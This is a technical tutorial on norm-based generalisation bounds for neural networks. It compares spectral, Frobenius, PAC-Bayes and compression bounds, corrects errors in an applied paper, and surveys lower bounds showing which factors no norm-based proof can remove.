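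Swapping rows and columns in the (2,1) norm is an easy mistake to miss in square layers, where the two values may be similar. The error is clearer in layers with very different numbers of inputs and outputs. For a layer with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and equal weights, the wrong value is 8.9 times too large. A quick way to check the calculation is to use a layer with one output unit, where the (2,1) norm must equal the Euclidean norm of the weight vector.

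Choosing the reference matrices after training can make the bound arbitrarily small. If $M_i=A_i$ in every layer, all the distances are zero and the complexity term in Lemma A.8 vanishes. Rounded copies of the trained weights, or weights from the second-to-last epoch, have almost the same effect. The random-label test exposes this error because the supposed bound will be close to zero for a network that is wrong 90% of the time.

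Rescaling a network changes its unnormalised margins, so one can check the calculation by multiplying the last weight matrix and γ by 10. With a zero reference matrix, the complexity term in Lemma A.8 should stay the same. Plots of normalised margins remove the effect of rescaling by dividing each margin by $R_{\mathcal A}\|X\|_F/n$. In the worked case this divisor is 17, so a margin of 10 becomes 0.59.

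Finally, some papers report a correlation as if it were a guarantee. Bounds of 10,000 and 20,000 might rank two networks correctly, but both allow a test error of 100%. Readers can spot this mistake when a paper gives a correlation coefficient or a rescaled plot without the value of the bound. The correlation is also unreliable, since *Bound to Disagree* notes that norm-based bounds sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation.

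### A recent applied example

*Query-Efficient Quantum Approximate Optimization via Graph-Conditioned Trust Regions* (Huynh, 2026) reports a generalisation gap of at most 7.07 for a neural network trained on 240 graphs. For each graph, the network predicts a normal distribution over four angles that control a quantum optimisation algorithm. The loss is the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variances. This sum can exceed 1, so a bound of 7.07 is not automatically vacuous.

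The formula for the gap is

$$\frac{4B_x\prod_\ell s_\ell}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{2L\ln(2d)}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $B_x=2.1$ is the largest input norm, the L = 3 layers have spectral norms $s_\ell$ of about 1.5, d = 64 is the hidden width, N = 240 and δ = 0.05. M is an upper limit on the loss. With these values the first term is 9.9, but the paper prints 4.94, having lost a factor of 2.

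The second term has a larger error. M must be an upper bound on the loss for every possible graph. Huynh calculates a bound of about 187 but then uses 8.1, the largest loss on the training set, which makes the term 2.13 instead of 49. With both corrections, the gap is at most 59, about seven times the largest training loss.

Even 59 is not a guaranteed bound, because the theorem assumes its estimate of the Rademacher complexity without proof. Huynh attributes the estimate to earlier work, including papers by Bartlett and colleagues and by Golowich and colleagues, but neither paper proves it. The estimate takes the product of spectral norms from Bartlett and colleagues' 2017 bound but drops that bound's (2,1) correction. It then adds the $\sqrt L$ factor from Golowich and colleagues' bound, which requires Frobenius norms. It also leaves out the Lipschitz constants of the squared loss and of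 the layer normalisation that follows each layer.

Huynh calls the bound loose but considers it tighter than an estimate of 12.4 based on the number of parameters. The formula for that estimate, $\sqrt{D\ln N/N}$ with D = 37,000, gives 29 rather than the printed 12.4, which omits the logarithm.

The paper does not report the actual gap, but it has 48 test graphs of the same size as the training graphs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. If we treat the test graphs as independent draws and use the correct M = 187, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the expected loss is at most 33 above the average test loss. This guarantee is also weak, but its margin is smaller than 59, and it requires no assumption about the network's weights.

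## Choosing between this bound and others

The three-layer network in the worked case had a complexity term of about 10,200, which guarantees nothing. Most alternatives to the 2017 bound have the same outline. They add to the training loss a term of the form

$$\frac{C\times(\text{input norm})}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

and they differ in the complexity C, in how they measure the inputs, and in the constants and logarithms in front.

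### The alternatives in one notation

Let b be the root-mean-square input norm $\|X\|_F/\sqrt n$, and let B be the largest norm of any possible input, including those outside the sample. Let P be the product of the spectral norms. All networks here are ReLU networks with L layers of width W.

Parameter counting uses neither norms nor margins. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) cites a VC dimension of about $L^2W^2$ for these networks, the number of weights times the depth, so the generalisation gap is at most about $LW/\sqrt n$.

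Bartlett started the scale-sensitive analysis of networks in 1996, when he argued that generalisation depends more on the size of the weights than on their number. His analysis measures layer $i$ by $\alpha_i$, the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any one unit. Golowich and colleagues prove a modern version for any depth, in which C is about $\sqrt{L+\ln W}\,\prod_i\alpha_i$. Their input norm averages each coordinate over the examples and then takes the largest result, so it never exceeds b.

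In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used Frobenius norms to obtain $C=2^L\prod_i\|A_i\|_F$. The peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues, described earlier, reduces the factor $2^L$ to about $\sqrt L$.

| Bound | Complexity C | Input norm |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | $LW$ (no margin) | none |
| Absolute weights per unit | $\sqrt{L+\ln W}\,\prod_i\alpha_i$ | largest coordinate, averaged over examples |
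| Frobenius product, 2015 | $2^L\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_F$ | B |
| Frobenius product, improved | $\sqrt L\,\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_F$ | b |
| PAC-Bayes | $P\,L\sqrt W\,\big(\sum_i\lVert A_i-M_i\rVert_F^2/\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2\big)^{1/2}$ | B |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017 | $R_{\mathcal A}=P\,\big(\sum_i r_i^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ | b |

The bounds in the last two rows multiply only the spectral norms across layers and combine the other norms in a sum. The bounds in the three rows above them multiply a larger norm at every layer, which matters little when that norm is close to 1 but makes the bound very loose when it is well above 1.

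### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theorems concern networks with random weights. They use a prior distribution over the weights, fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution, chosen after training. The average error of networks drawn from the posterior exceeds their average training error by at most a term of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$, where the KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If both distributions are normal with the same variance σ² in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

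Neyshabur and colleagues want a guarantee for one fixed network, so they take the trained weights w, add random noise u, and show that the noise hardly matters. Suppose that with probability at least 1/2 the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The difference between any two scores then changes by less than γ/2, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set

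$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;(\text{fraction of training margins}\le\gamma)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,\text{prior})+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

To check the condition on the noise, they prove a perturbation lemma. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer i, and suppose that $\|U_i\|_\sigma\le\|A_i\|_\sigma/L$ for every layer. Then for every input of length at most B, the vector of scores moves by at most

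$$e\,B\,P\,\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}.$$

The proof follows the change from layer to layer. If $\Delta_i$ is the distance between the outputs of the noisy and the original network at layer i, and $f_i(x)$ is the original output there, then

$$\Delta_{i+1}\;\le\;\big(\|A_{i+1}\|_\sigma+\|U_{i+1}\|_\sigma\big)\,\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|_\sigma\,\|f_i(x)\|.$$

The bracket is at most $(1+1/L)\|A_{i+1}\|_\sigma$, and $\|f_i(x)\|$ is at most B times the product of the first i spectral norms. The factors of $1+1/L$ multiply to less than e over L layers. The error recursion is the same as in the covering proof, with noise in place of the covering error.

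It remains to choose the noise level. A ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights double and another's halve, so one can assume that all spectral norms equal a common value β. Neyshabur and colleagues give every weight independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1/2, the spectral norm of the noise is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2W\ln(4LW)}$ in all layers at once. The largest σ for which the lemma keeps the change below γ/4 is about

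$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,B\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{W\ln(4LW)}}.$$

With a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is $\sum_i\|A_i\|_F^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and substituting σ gives the formula in the table. Centring the prior at the reference matrices instead replaces the Frobenius norms with Frobenius distances from those matrices. The factor $\sqrt W$ comes from adding noise to every weight, since the spectral norm of a matrix of independent noise grows like the square root of its width.

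The prior's variance cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proof uses a grid of values for β and applies a union bound over them. Because rebalancing leaves β as the only unknown, about $L\,n^{1/(2L)}$ grid points are enough, or about 19 for three layers and 60,000 examples.

The maximum B is essential to this argument. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy network and then transfers the result back to the original, so the two networks have to agree on new examples as well as on the training set. A cover only has to approximate outputs on the sample, so the 2017 proof can use the average b.

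### Why the final 2017 bound is never worse, apart from logarithms

Bartlett and colleagues derive the PAC-Bayes formula from their own with two inequalities. Let $a_1,\dots,a_W$ be the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}=\sum_ja_j\;\le\;\sqrt W\Big(\sum_ja_j^2\Big)^{1/2}=\sqrt W\,\|A_i-M_i\|_F.$$

For the sum over layers, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of $r_i^{2/3}$ is at most the cube root of the average of $r_i^2$. Multiplying by L and raising both sides to the power 3/2 gives

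$$\Big(\sum_ir_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\;\le\;L\,\Big(\sum_ir_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Since also b ≤ B, combining the three inequalities yields

$$b\,R_{\mathcal A}\;\le\;B\,P\,L\sqrt W\,\Big(\sum_i\frac{\|A_i-M_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|_\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all inputs have the greatest possible length, all units in each layer have equally long weight vectors after subtracting the reference, and all layers have the same ratio $r_i$.

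The first preprint of the 2017 paper used the sum of absolute entries instead of the (2,1) norm, and with that sum neither bound was always smaller than the other. Three 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each with spectral norm 1, show why.

| Matrix | Sum of absolute entries (preprint) | √W × Frobenius (PAC-Bayes) | (2,1) norm (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
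| Identity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A single entry of 1, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 31.6 | 1 |

The PAC-Bayes bound was better than the preprint's bound for dense weights but worse for extremely sparse ones. Neyshabur and colleagues accept that the bound in the final version is strictly better than their PAC-Bayes bound.

That comparison leaves out constants and logarithms, which reverse the order for the three-layer network in the worked case. If every input has length exactly 10 and the units in each layer have all moved equally far from the reference, the two bounds have identical norm factors. The formula above then allows noise with σ of about 0.00002, which gives a PAC-Bayes term of about 620. Lemma A.8 gives 10,200, and covering the network at one well-chosen scale gives about 17. All three are vacuous. The PAC-Bayes term would drop below 1 at roughly 23 billion examples, the Lemma A.8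 term at 52 trillion and the single-scale term at 5 billion, so it is worth calculating all three if a value is needed.

The permitted noise is also very small, because the perturbation lemma must cover the case where every later layer stretches the noise by its full spectral norm. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with spectral norm 2 has entries of about 0.03, which is about 1,500 times σ.

### Orthogonal layers and layers close to rank one

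An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1. Its rows also have length 1, so a W × W orthogonal matrix has (2,1) norm W. With zero reference matrices, L such layers give

$$R_{\mathcal A}=L^{3/2}\,W.$$

Since no layer increases the norm of its input, the average positive margin is at most $\sqrt2\,b$ and the average ramp loss is at least $1-\sqrt2\,b/\gamma$. The bound can therefore be below 1 only if $bR_{\mathcal A}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is smaller than $\sqrt2\,b/\gamma$, which requires $n>L^3W^2/2$ even without constants and logarithms. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million weights and would need more than 500 million examples, while the VC formula $L^2W^2$ gives 100 million. Here the spectral-norm bound is no better than one based on counting parameters, although it is presented as independent of the parameter count.

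Layers of rank one are at the other extreme, and pass on only one number per example. The table gives C for ten layers of width 1,000 in four cases. Every layer has spectral norm 1 and every reference matrix is zero. The entries of the dense orthogonal matrix all have the same absolute value.

| Bound | Identity | Dense orthogonal | Every entry 1/W | A single entry of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
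| Absolute weights per unit | 4.1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Frobenius product, 2015 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Frobenius product, improved | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| PAC-Bayes | 31,600 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 31.6 |

A low-rank matrix can still have a large (2,1) norm. The matrix with every entry 1/W has rank one, but its (2,1) norm is 31.6 because its output is spread over 1,000 units. Both rank-one matrices have Frobenius norm 1, which is why the improved Frobenius bound is so much smaller for them. The bound based on absolute weights does well whenever every unit has few sizeable incoming weights, even if the layer has full rank.

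The advantage of the Frobenius product disappears quickly as the layers become less close to rank one. Suppose all ten layers have the same ratio f of Frobenius norm to spectral norm, and all units in a layer have weight vectors of equal length. The improved Frobenius bound then has $C=\sqrt{10}\,f^{10}P$, and the 2017 bound has $C=1{,}000\,f\,P$. At f = 1.1 these are 8.2P and 1,100P. They are equal near f = 1.9, and at f = 3 they are about 187,000P and 3,000P. A random square matrix of this width has f of about 16, so a Frobenius product suits only layers with one strongly dominant direction.

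Neyshabur and colleagues ask when either spectral bound can improve on parameter counting. In the most favourable case, where $BP/\gamma$ is about 1, the PAC-Bayes bound needs f to be well below $\sqrt{W/L}$. By the same calculation, the final 2017 bound needs the (2,1) ratio to be well below $W/\sqrt L$. For ten layers of width 1,000, these limits are 10 and 316. Random matrices exceed both, with ratios of about 16 and 500. Norm-based bounds therefore beat parameter counting only if training has produced structure, such as similar units, low rank or sparsity.

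Golowich and colleagues use near-rank-one structure to remove depth altogether. Suppose the product of the Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. The ratios f of the individual layers then multiply to at most M/Γ, so among the first r layers at least one must have a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$, which is close to 1 for large r. Replacing that layer by its best rank-one approximation changes the output by at most

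$$B\,P\,\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(M/\Gamma)}{r}}.$$

Everything after the replaced layer is a function of one number, and such functions add little complexity, so the whole network is about as complex as one with r layers. Balancing the approximation error against the complexity of r layers gives a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring logarithms, it is smaller than the version with $\sqrt{L/n}$ only if L exceeds $\sqrt n$, which is about 245 layers for 60,000 examples. Golowich and colleagues also call it quite restrictive to assume that M stays bounded, since Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer make M equal to $2^L$.

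### Convolutional networks and transformers

For convolutional networks, a bound that counts each filter only once is a better choice than the original 2017 bound. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* gives such a bound, and Lemma 3.2 alone shows why it is possible.

We can cut every image into the patches that the filters see and make each patch one row of a new matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the flattened filters gives the layer's outputs in a different arrangement, so distances between outputs do not change. With 3 × 3 filters, the overlap between patches makes the Frobenius norm of the patch matrix at most three times that of the original features. The lemma then applies with three times the (2,1) norm of the filters in place of the (2,1) norm of the full convolution. For the earlier layer with 64 filters, this replaces 65,536 with 192 and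 reduces the log covering number by a factor of about 117,000, the square of their ratio. The rest of the proof stays the same, but the spectral product must still use the norm of the whole convolution.

The theorem does not cover transformers. An attention layer replaces each token's features with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products of two feature vectors. Doubling the features quadruples the scores that determine the weights, so the layer has no fixed Lipschitz constant unless something limits the size of the features. In the transformers that Trauger and Tewari analyse, the normalisation step provides that limit. Their bound does not grow with sequence length, so for a transformer classifier with long inputs it is more suitable than one adapted from the 2017 theorem. It still assumes that the labelled sequences are independent of one another, which the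 tokens within a text are not.

### Weights that stay near their initial values

Gradient training often moves the weights of a wide network only a short distance. The 2017 bound can benefit from this through its reference matrices, but it measures the distance in the (2,1) norm, which can grow with the square root of the width even if the Frobenius distance stays constant. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) removes this growth for networks with one hidden layer.

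Take a network with m hidden units and one output. Let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit j, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values, and $v_j$ the unit's output weight. Lei and Xie measure the network by a path norm,

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\big\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\big\|.$$

If $G_0$ is the feature matrix of the hidden layer at its initial weights, their bound on the generalisation gap for the ReLU and a 1-Lipschitz loss is, up to logarithms and the confidence term,

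$$\frac{\|v\|\,\|G_0\|_F}{n}+\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|_F}{n}.$$

The first term contains a root-mean-square norm of hidden features, with no worst case over hidden weights, because the initial weights do not depend on the data. The initial features are therefore fixed functions of the input, and only the output weights vary, as in the linear case.

The second term accounts for the changes made by training. Lei and Xie divide the change in each unit's output by the distance the unit moved, and group the units by distance into ranges that double in size. Within one range, these rescaled changes have a Rademacher complexity of at most $2\|X\|_F/n$. Taking the maximum over all units and ranges adds only a logarithmic dependence on m. Multiplying back by the distances and output weights then gives κ.

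Suppose $2^{18}$ hidden units have output weights of ±1/512 and all move equally far, with a total Frobenius distance of 1. Then κ = 1, but the (2,1) distance and the corresponding term of the 2017 bound are both 512.

Lei and Xie trained such networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also trained networks to separate aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The largest network had $2^{18}$ hidden units and more than 200 million weights. Lei and Xie calculated their bound and eight earlier ones with all constants included, and only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting.

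This is strong evidence that measuring the change unit by unit removes a real inefficiency. The setting is favourable, though, because the tasks are easy, all inputs have length 1, and training stopped early, once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 epochs for the digits and 50 for CIFAR-10. The theorem bounds the generalisation gap, so a guarantee on new data must add the training loss. Their paper has no comparable result for deeper networks, where the features entering a later layer change during training along with its weights.

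### Shaping the noise

The PAC-Bayes bound can improve in another way, by putting less noise where the network is sensitive. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, replace equal noise in every weight by noise with covariance $\sigma^2R$ and choose R to make the KL divergence small. They describe the network's sensitivity by a matrix S, which must satisfy

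$$\max_k\big|f_{w+u}(x)_k-f_w(x)_k\big|\;\le\;\|Su\|$$

for every permitted input x. Minimising an upper bound on the KL divergence then gives

$$R=\Big(I+\frac{16\,c\,\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}\,S^\top S\Big)^{-1},\qquad c\approx4.05.$$

R is small in directions where S is large. Each choice of S gives a different generalisation bound, so the framework's usefulness depends on which matrices S provably satisfy the condition.

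The simplest choice, a multiple of the identity for each layer, satisfies the condition. Under the square root, the resulting bound has $W^2$ where the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues has $W\ln(LW)$, so for ten layers of width 1,000 it is about ten times larger. It is larger because the proof bounds the spectral norm of the noise by its Frobenius norm, which for a square matrix of independent noise is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt W/2$. A variant for residual networks replaces each spectral norm in the product by that norm plus 1.

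A low-rank choice of S would make the bound about 30 times smaller for a network with ten classes. For any one input, a network with K outputs can respond to small weight changes in only K independent directions per layer, and the resulting formula has K in place of $W\ln(LW)$. But the derivation uses a first-order approximation to the change in the output, while the theorem requires the inequality to hold for the actual network. The K directions also differ from one input to the next, and a single matrix S has to work for all of them. The formula is therefore a heuristic until a proof deals with both problems.

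The version for convolutions that wrap around at the edges has a similar gap, because it treats the ReLU as if it commuted with the Fourier transform. Yi and colleagues calculate none of these bounds for a trained network in their main text. For a rigorous bound on a fully connected network, the earlier PAC-Bayes theorem or the 2017 theorem remains the better choice.

### Bounds with values below 1

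The most successful way to get a useful number has been to measure the effect of noise instead of deriving it from norms. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy took a trained network, gave each weight its own noise level, and used gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound over the noise levels and the centre of the distribution over weights. They used 55,000 MNIST images in two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. For a network with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights, they obtained a bound of 16.1%, compared with a test error of 3.4%. With random labels the bound was 1.35, which is vacuous, as it should be. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that this computational approach gives much tighter bounds than their theorem or that of Bartlett and colleagues.

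The perturbation lemma is a worst-case bound over inputs and over directions of noise at every layer. Dziugaite and Roy instead average the error over the training examples and over random draws of the noise, so directions that rarely matter add little to the bound. Their guarantee applies to the randomised network, which draws new weights for every prediction, not to the original one. It also gives no formula that connects generalisation to norms or margins.

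Compression bounds are another route to small values. Fix a code for networks before seeing the data, such that no code word is the beginning of another. Give a network whose code has s bits a share $2^{-s}$ of the permitted failure probability. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the code has a generalisation gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

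With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a compression bound guarantees a generalisation gap of at most 0.5 if the network can be encoded in about 43,000 bits (5.4 kilobytes) or fewer. For a gap of at most 0.1, the limit is about 216 bytes. The number of weights does not matter if the network compresses well, but the guarantee applies to the compressed network.

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes noise in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They compressed an image classifier for 1,000 classes to about 450 kilobytes and bounded its error at 96.5%. Random guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the bound was non-vacuous but very weak. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues trained networks within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, which makes the compressed network much smaller. Their error bounds were 93.5% on ImageNet and 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

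The same approach extends to language models, for which no norm-based bound comes close to a useful value. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) treats whole documents as independent examples and compresses a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. It guarantees that the compressed model predicts the wrong next token at most 96.4% of the time and has a loss of at most 12.1 bits per token. Uniform guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

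A 2024 follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens instead of documents, which makes n far larger. It uses inequalities for dependent sequences and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the guarantee covers new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not entirely new documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, by Finzi and colleagues (2025), tightened such bounds by using the variance of the loss. They found that the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as models grow, provided that the training data grows in proportion, because larger models have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when their weights are stored in fewer bits.

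A held-out test set is an alternative to all of these methods for certifying a single trained model. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured test error, for any architecture. A bound calculated from the training data is worth using if no examples can be spared for testing, or if the aim is to learn which properties of a network make it generalise. For the second aim, a formula in norms and margins can be informative even when its value is far above 1, provided that it rises and falls with the actual generalisation gap.

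## Which factors no norm-based proof can remove

The bounds compared so far differ in the norms they use and in how they grow with depth and width. Lower bounds on Rademacher complexity show which of these factors no improvement in the proofs could remove.

### What a lower bound rules out

A proof that uses only limits on certain norms must hold for every network within those limits. If the class of all such networks has a Rademacher complexity of at least 0.1, no such proof can give a bound below 0.1. A proof that also uses other information, such as features measured on the training data, can work with a smaller class and give a bound below 0.1. A lower bound on the complexity also does not set a minimum error for a trained network, which may be far from the worst in its class.

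Rademacher complexity also grows with the scale of the scores, which does not affect error rates. For example, if the inputs are +1 and −1, the functions $x\mapsto wx$ with $|w|\le a$ have a complexity of about $0.8\,a/\sqrt n$. But apart from $w=0$, these functions give only two classifiers, one for each sign of $w$, and both have a small generalisation gap whatever the value of $a$.

For this reason, *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) states its lower bounds in terms of the fat-shattering dimension. A class shatters N points with margin ε if there is a threshold s such that, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class is at least s + ε on the points labelled 1 and at most s − ε on the points labelled 0. The largest such N is the fat-shattering dimension. Up to constants, it is a lower bound on the number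 of examples needed to learn to accuracy ε when the guarantee must hold for every data distribution.

*Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (2026) also treats the two questions separately. It proves a lower bound on the complexity of a class of networks. Then, for a fixed bounded linear loss, it derives a limit on all learning algorithms directly from the learning problem.

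### The product of spectral norms has to stay

Theorem 3.4 of Bartlett and colleagues concerns ReLU networks with one output and at least two units in every other layer, counting the input. Stated correctly, there is a constant c > 0 such that for every data set and every r > 0

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\Big(\big\{F_{\mathcal A}:\textstyle\prod_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\le r\big\}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{c\,r\,\|X\|_F}{n}.$$

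The paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes a factor of 1/n, but the last lines of the proof drop it, so it is missing from the printed right-hand side. The printed version cannot hold for a fixed c. No network in the class has an output larger than $r\|x\|$, so the complexity is at most $r\|X\|_F/\sqrt n$, which is less than $c\,r\|X\|_F$ once n exceeds $1/c^2$.

The proof constructs linear functions out of ReLU networks. Take any vector a of length at most r/2, and let the network have at least two layers. Give the first layer the rows $a^\top$ and $-a^\top$, with zeros elsewhere. Let each middle layer copy the first two units, and let the last layer subtract the second unit from the first. With $t=\langle a,x\rangle$, the first layer outputs max(0, t) and max(0, −t). The middle layers leave these unchanged because neither is negative, and the network's output is

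$$\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)=t.$$

The first and last layers have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ and $\sqrt2$, and the middle layers have norm 1, so the product is $2\|a\|$, which is at most $r$ when $\|a\|\le r/2$. The class therefore contains every linear function whose weight vector has length at most $r/2$, and its complexity is at least that of these linear functions. The lower bound in the first section shows that their complexity is at least $r\|X\|_F/(2\sqrt2\,n)$, so $c$ can be about 0.35.

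This result holds for every data set, not just an unfavourable one. A proof that uses only the product of the spectral norms can remove neither that product nor $\|X\|_F$. The average over inputs in the 2017 bound is therefore the right quantity, up to a constant.

The spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices cannot replace the product of their spectral norms. A ReLU network with one input x, first-layer weights 1 and −1, and last-layer weights 1 and 1 computes |x|, even though its two matrices multiply to zero.

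*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) applies the argument to activations other than the ReLU by building networks that are linear up to a small error.

The lower bound has no counterpart to the (2,1) correction, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. The networks used to prove the lower bound have small (2,1) norms. With zero reference matrices, the ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm is $\sqrt2$ in the first layer, 2 in the middle layers and 1 in the last. For ten layers the correction is still about 58, so even without constants and logarithms the upper bound is more than 160 times the lower bound. Either the correction is partly an artefact of the upper bound's proof, or a lower bound that includes it has to use networks that compute nonlinear functions.

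### Spectral norms alone let complexity grow with width

Golowich and colleagues show that a class limited only by spectral norms can become more complex as its networks get wider. They work with Schatten p-norms, which apply the usual p-norm to a matrix's singular values. The case p = 2 is the Frobenius norm, and p = ∞ is the spectral norm. If layer i has a Schatten norm of at most $M_i$ and inputs have length at most B, then for some data set and some $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz loss the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

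$$\frac{B\prod_iM_i}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;W^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/p)}.$$

The width factor is $\sqrt W$ for spectral norms and disappears for Frobenius norms.

The proof uses only one matrix. Let every input have length B and lie along one of W axes, with n/W inputs on each. The network multiplies the input by a diagonal matrix with entries $w_k$ and outputs the largest coordinate of the result, which is $B\max(0,w_k)$ for an input on axis k.

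Under a spectral limit of 1, each $w_k$ can be 1 or −1 independently of the others. The best function has $w_k=1$ exactly when the random signs on axis k have a positive sum. Each axis then contributes about $0.4B\sqrt{n/W}$, and the complexity is about $0.4B\sqrt{W/n}$. Under a Frobenius limit of 1, the squares of the $w_k$ must sum to at most 1, and the complexity is at most $0.71B/\sqrt n$. For W = 1,000, n = 60,000 and B = 1, the complexity is about 0.052 under the spectral limit and at most about 0.0029 under the Frobenius limit.

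This lower bound needs specially chosen data, and its activation takes a maximum over all units rather than acting on each unit separately. It also grows only like $\sqrt W$, while the 2017 upper bound for this class grows like $W$, because the identity matrix satisfies the spectral limit and has a (2,1) norm of $W$.

Neither lower bound contains a separate factor for depth. Golowich and colleagues point out that covering all functions with a given Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound that uses only spectral norms and has no depth factor. However, this bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ for inputs of dimension d. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.99, so the bound is of no practical use. For Frobenius norms, *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) gives a better result. It refines the peeling bound by using both the Frobenius and the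 spectral norm of each layer, which often removes the explicit depth factor.

### One hidden layer

Vardi and colleagues prove that width matters for ordinary ReLU networks too. Their networks compute $v^\top\sigma(Ax)$ with m hidden units, where $\|v\|\le t$, $\|A\|_\sigma\le s$ and inputs have length at most B. If the input dimension is large enough, this class can shatter

$$N=c\,\Big(\frac{s\,t\,B}{\epsilon}\Big)^2m$$

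points with margin ε, provided that this number is large enough compared with m and $s^2$. Because the result concerns shattering, large scores alone cannot explain it. With only spectral limits, the number of examples needed in the worst case really does grow with the width.

The proof uses the fact that a random matrix can have a much smaller spectral norm than its positive part. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with random entries of ±0.01 has a spectral norm of about 2. Replacing the negative entries with zero raises the norm to about 50, because no negative entries are left to cancel the positive ones.

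The following construction shatters N perpendicular inputs of length B. Every pair of hidden unit and input gets a random sign. For a given labelling, A maps each input labelled 1 to δ times its vector of signs, and each input labelled 0 to zero. Because the signs are random, the spectral norm of A is only about $\delta(\sqrt m+\sqrt N)/B$. After the ReLU, about m/2 hidden units have value δ for an input labelled 1, and the rest are zero. If every output weight is $t/\sqrt m$, the output for that input is about $t\delta\sqrt m/2$. Without the ReLU, the positive and negative values would nearly cancel. Choosing the largest δ that the limit s allows, and requiring the output to be at least 2ε, gives the formula for N.

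A limit on the Frobenius norm prevents this construction. If $\|A\|_F\le F$, about $(tFB/\epsilon)^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithms, for any number of hidden units and any 1-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. The two results are consistent, since a matrix with m rows and spectral norm s has a Frobenius norm of at most $s\sqrt m$, and substituting this for F gives the lower bound.

For one hidden layer, one output and zero reference matrices, the (2,1) norm in the 2017 bound is therefore larger than necessary by a factor of up to $\sqrt m$. The Frobenius norm is also linked to training. Vardi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient methods with a logistic loss favour ReLU networks with a small sum of squared weights. Scale can be shifted between the two layers without changing the output, so minimising this sum amounts to minimising $\|v\|\,\|A\|_F$.

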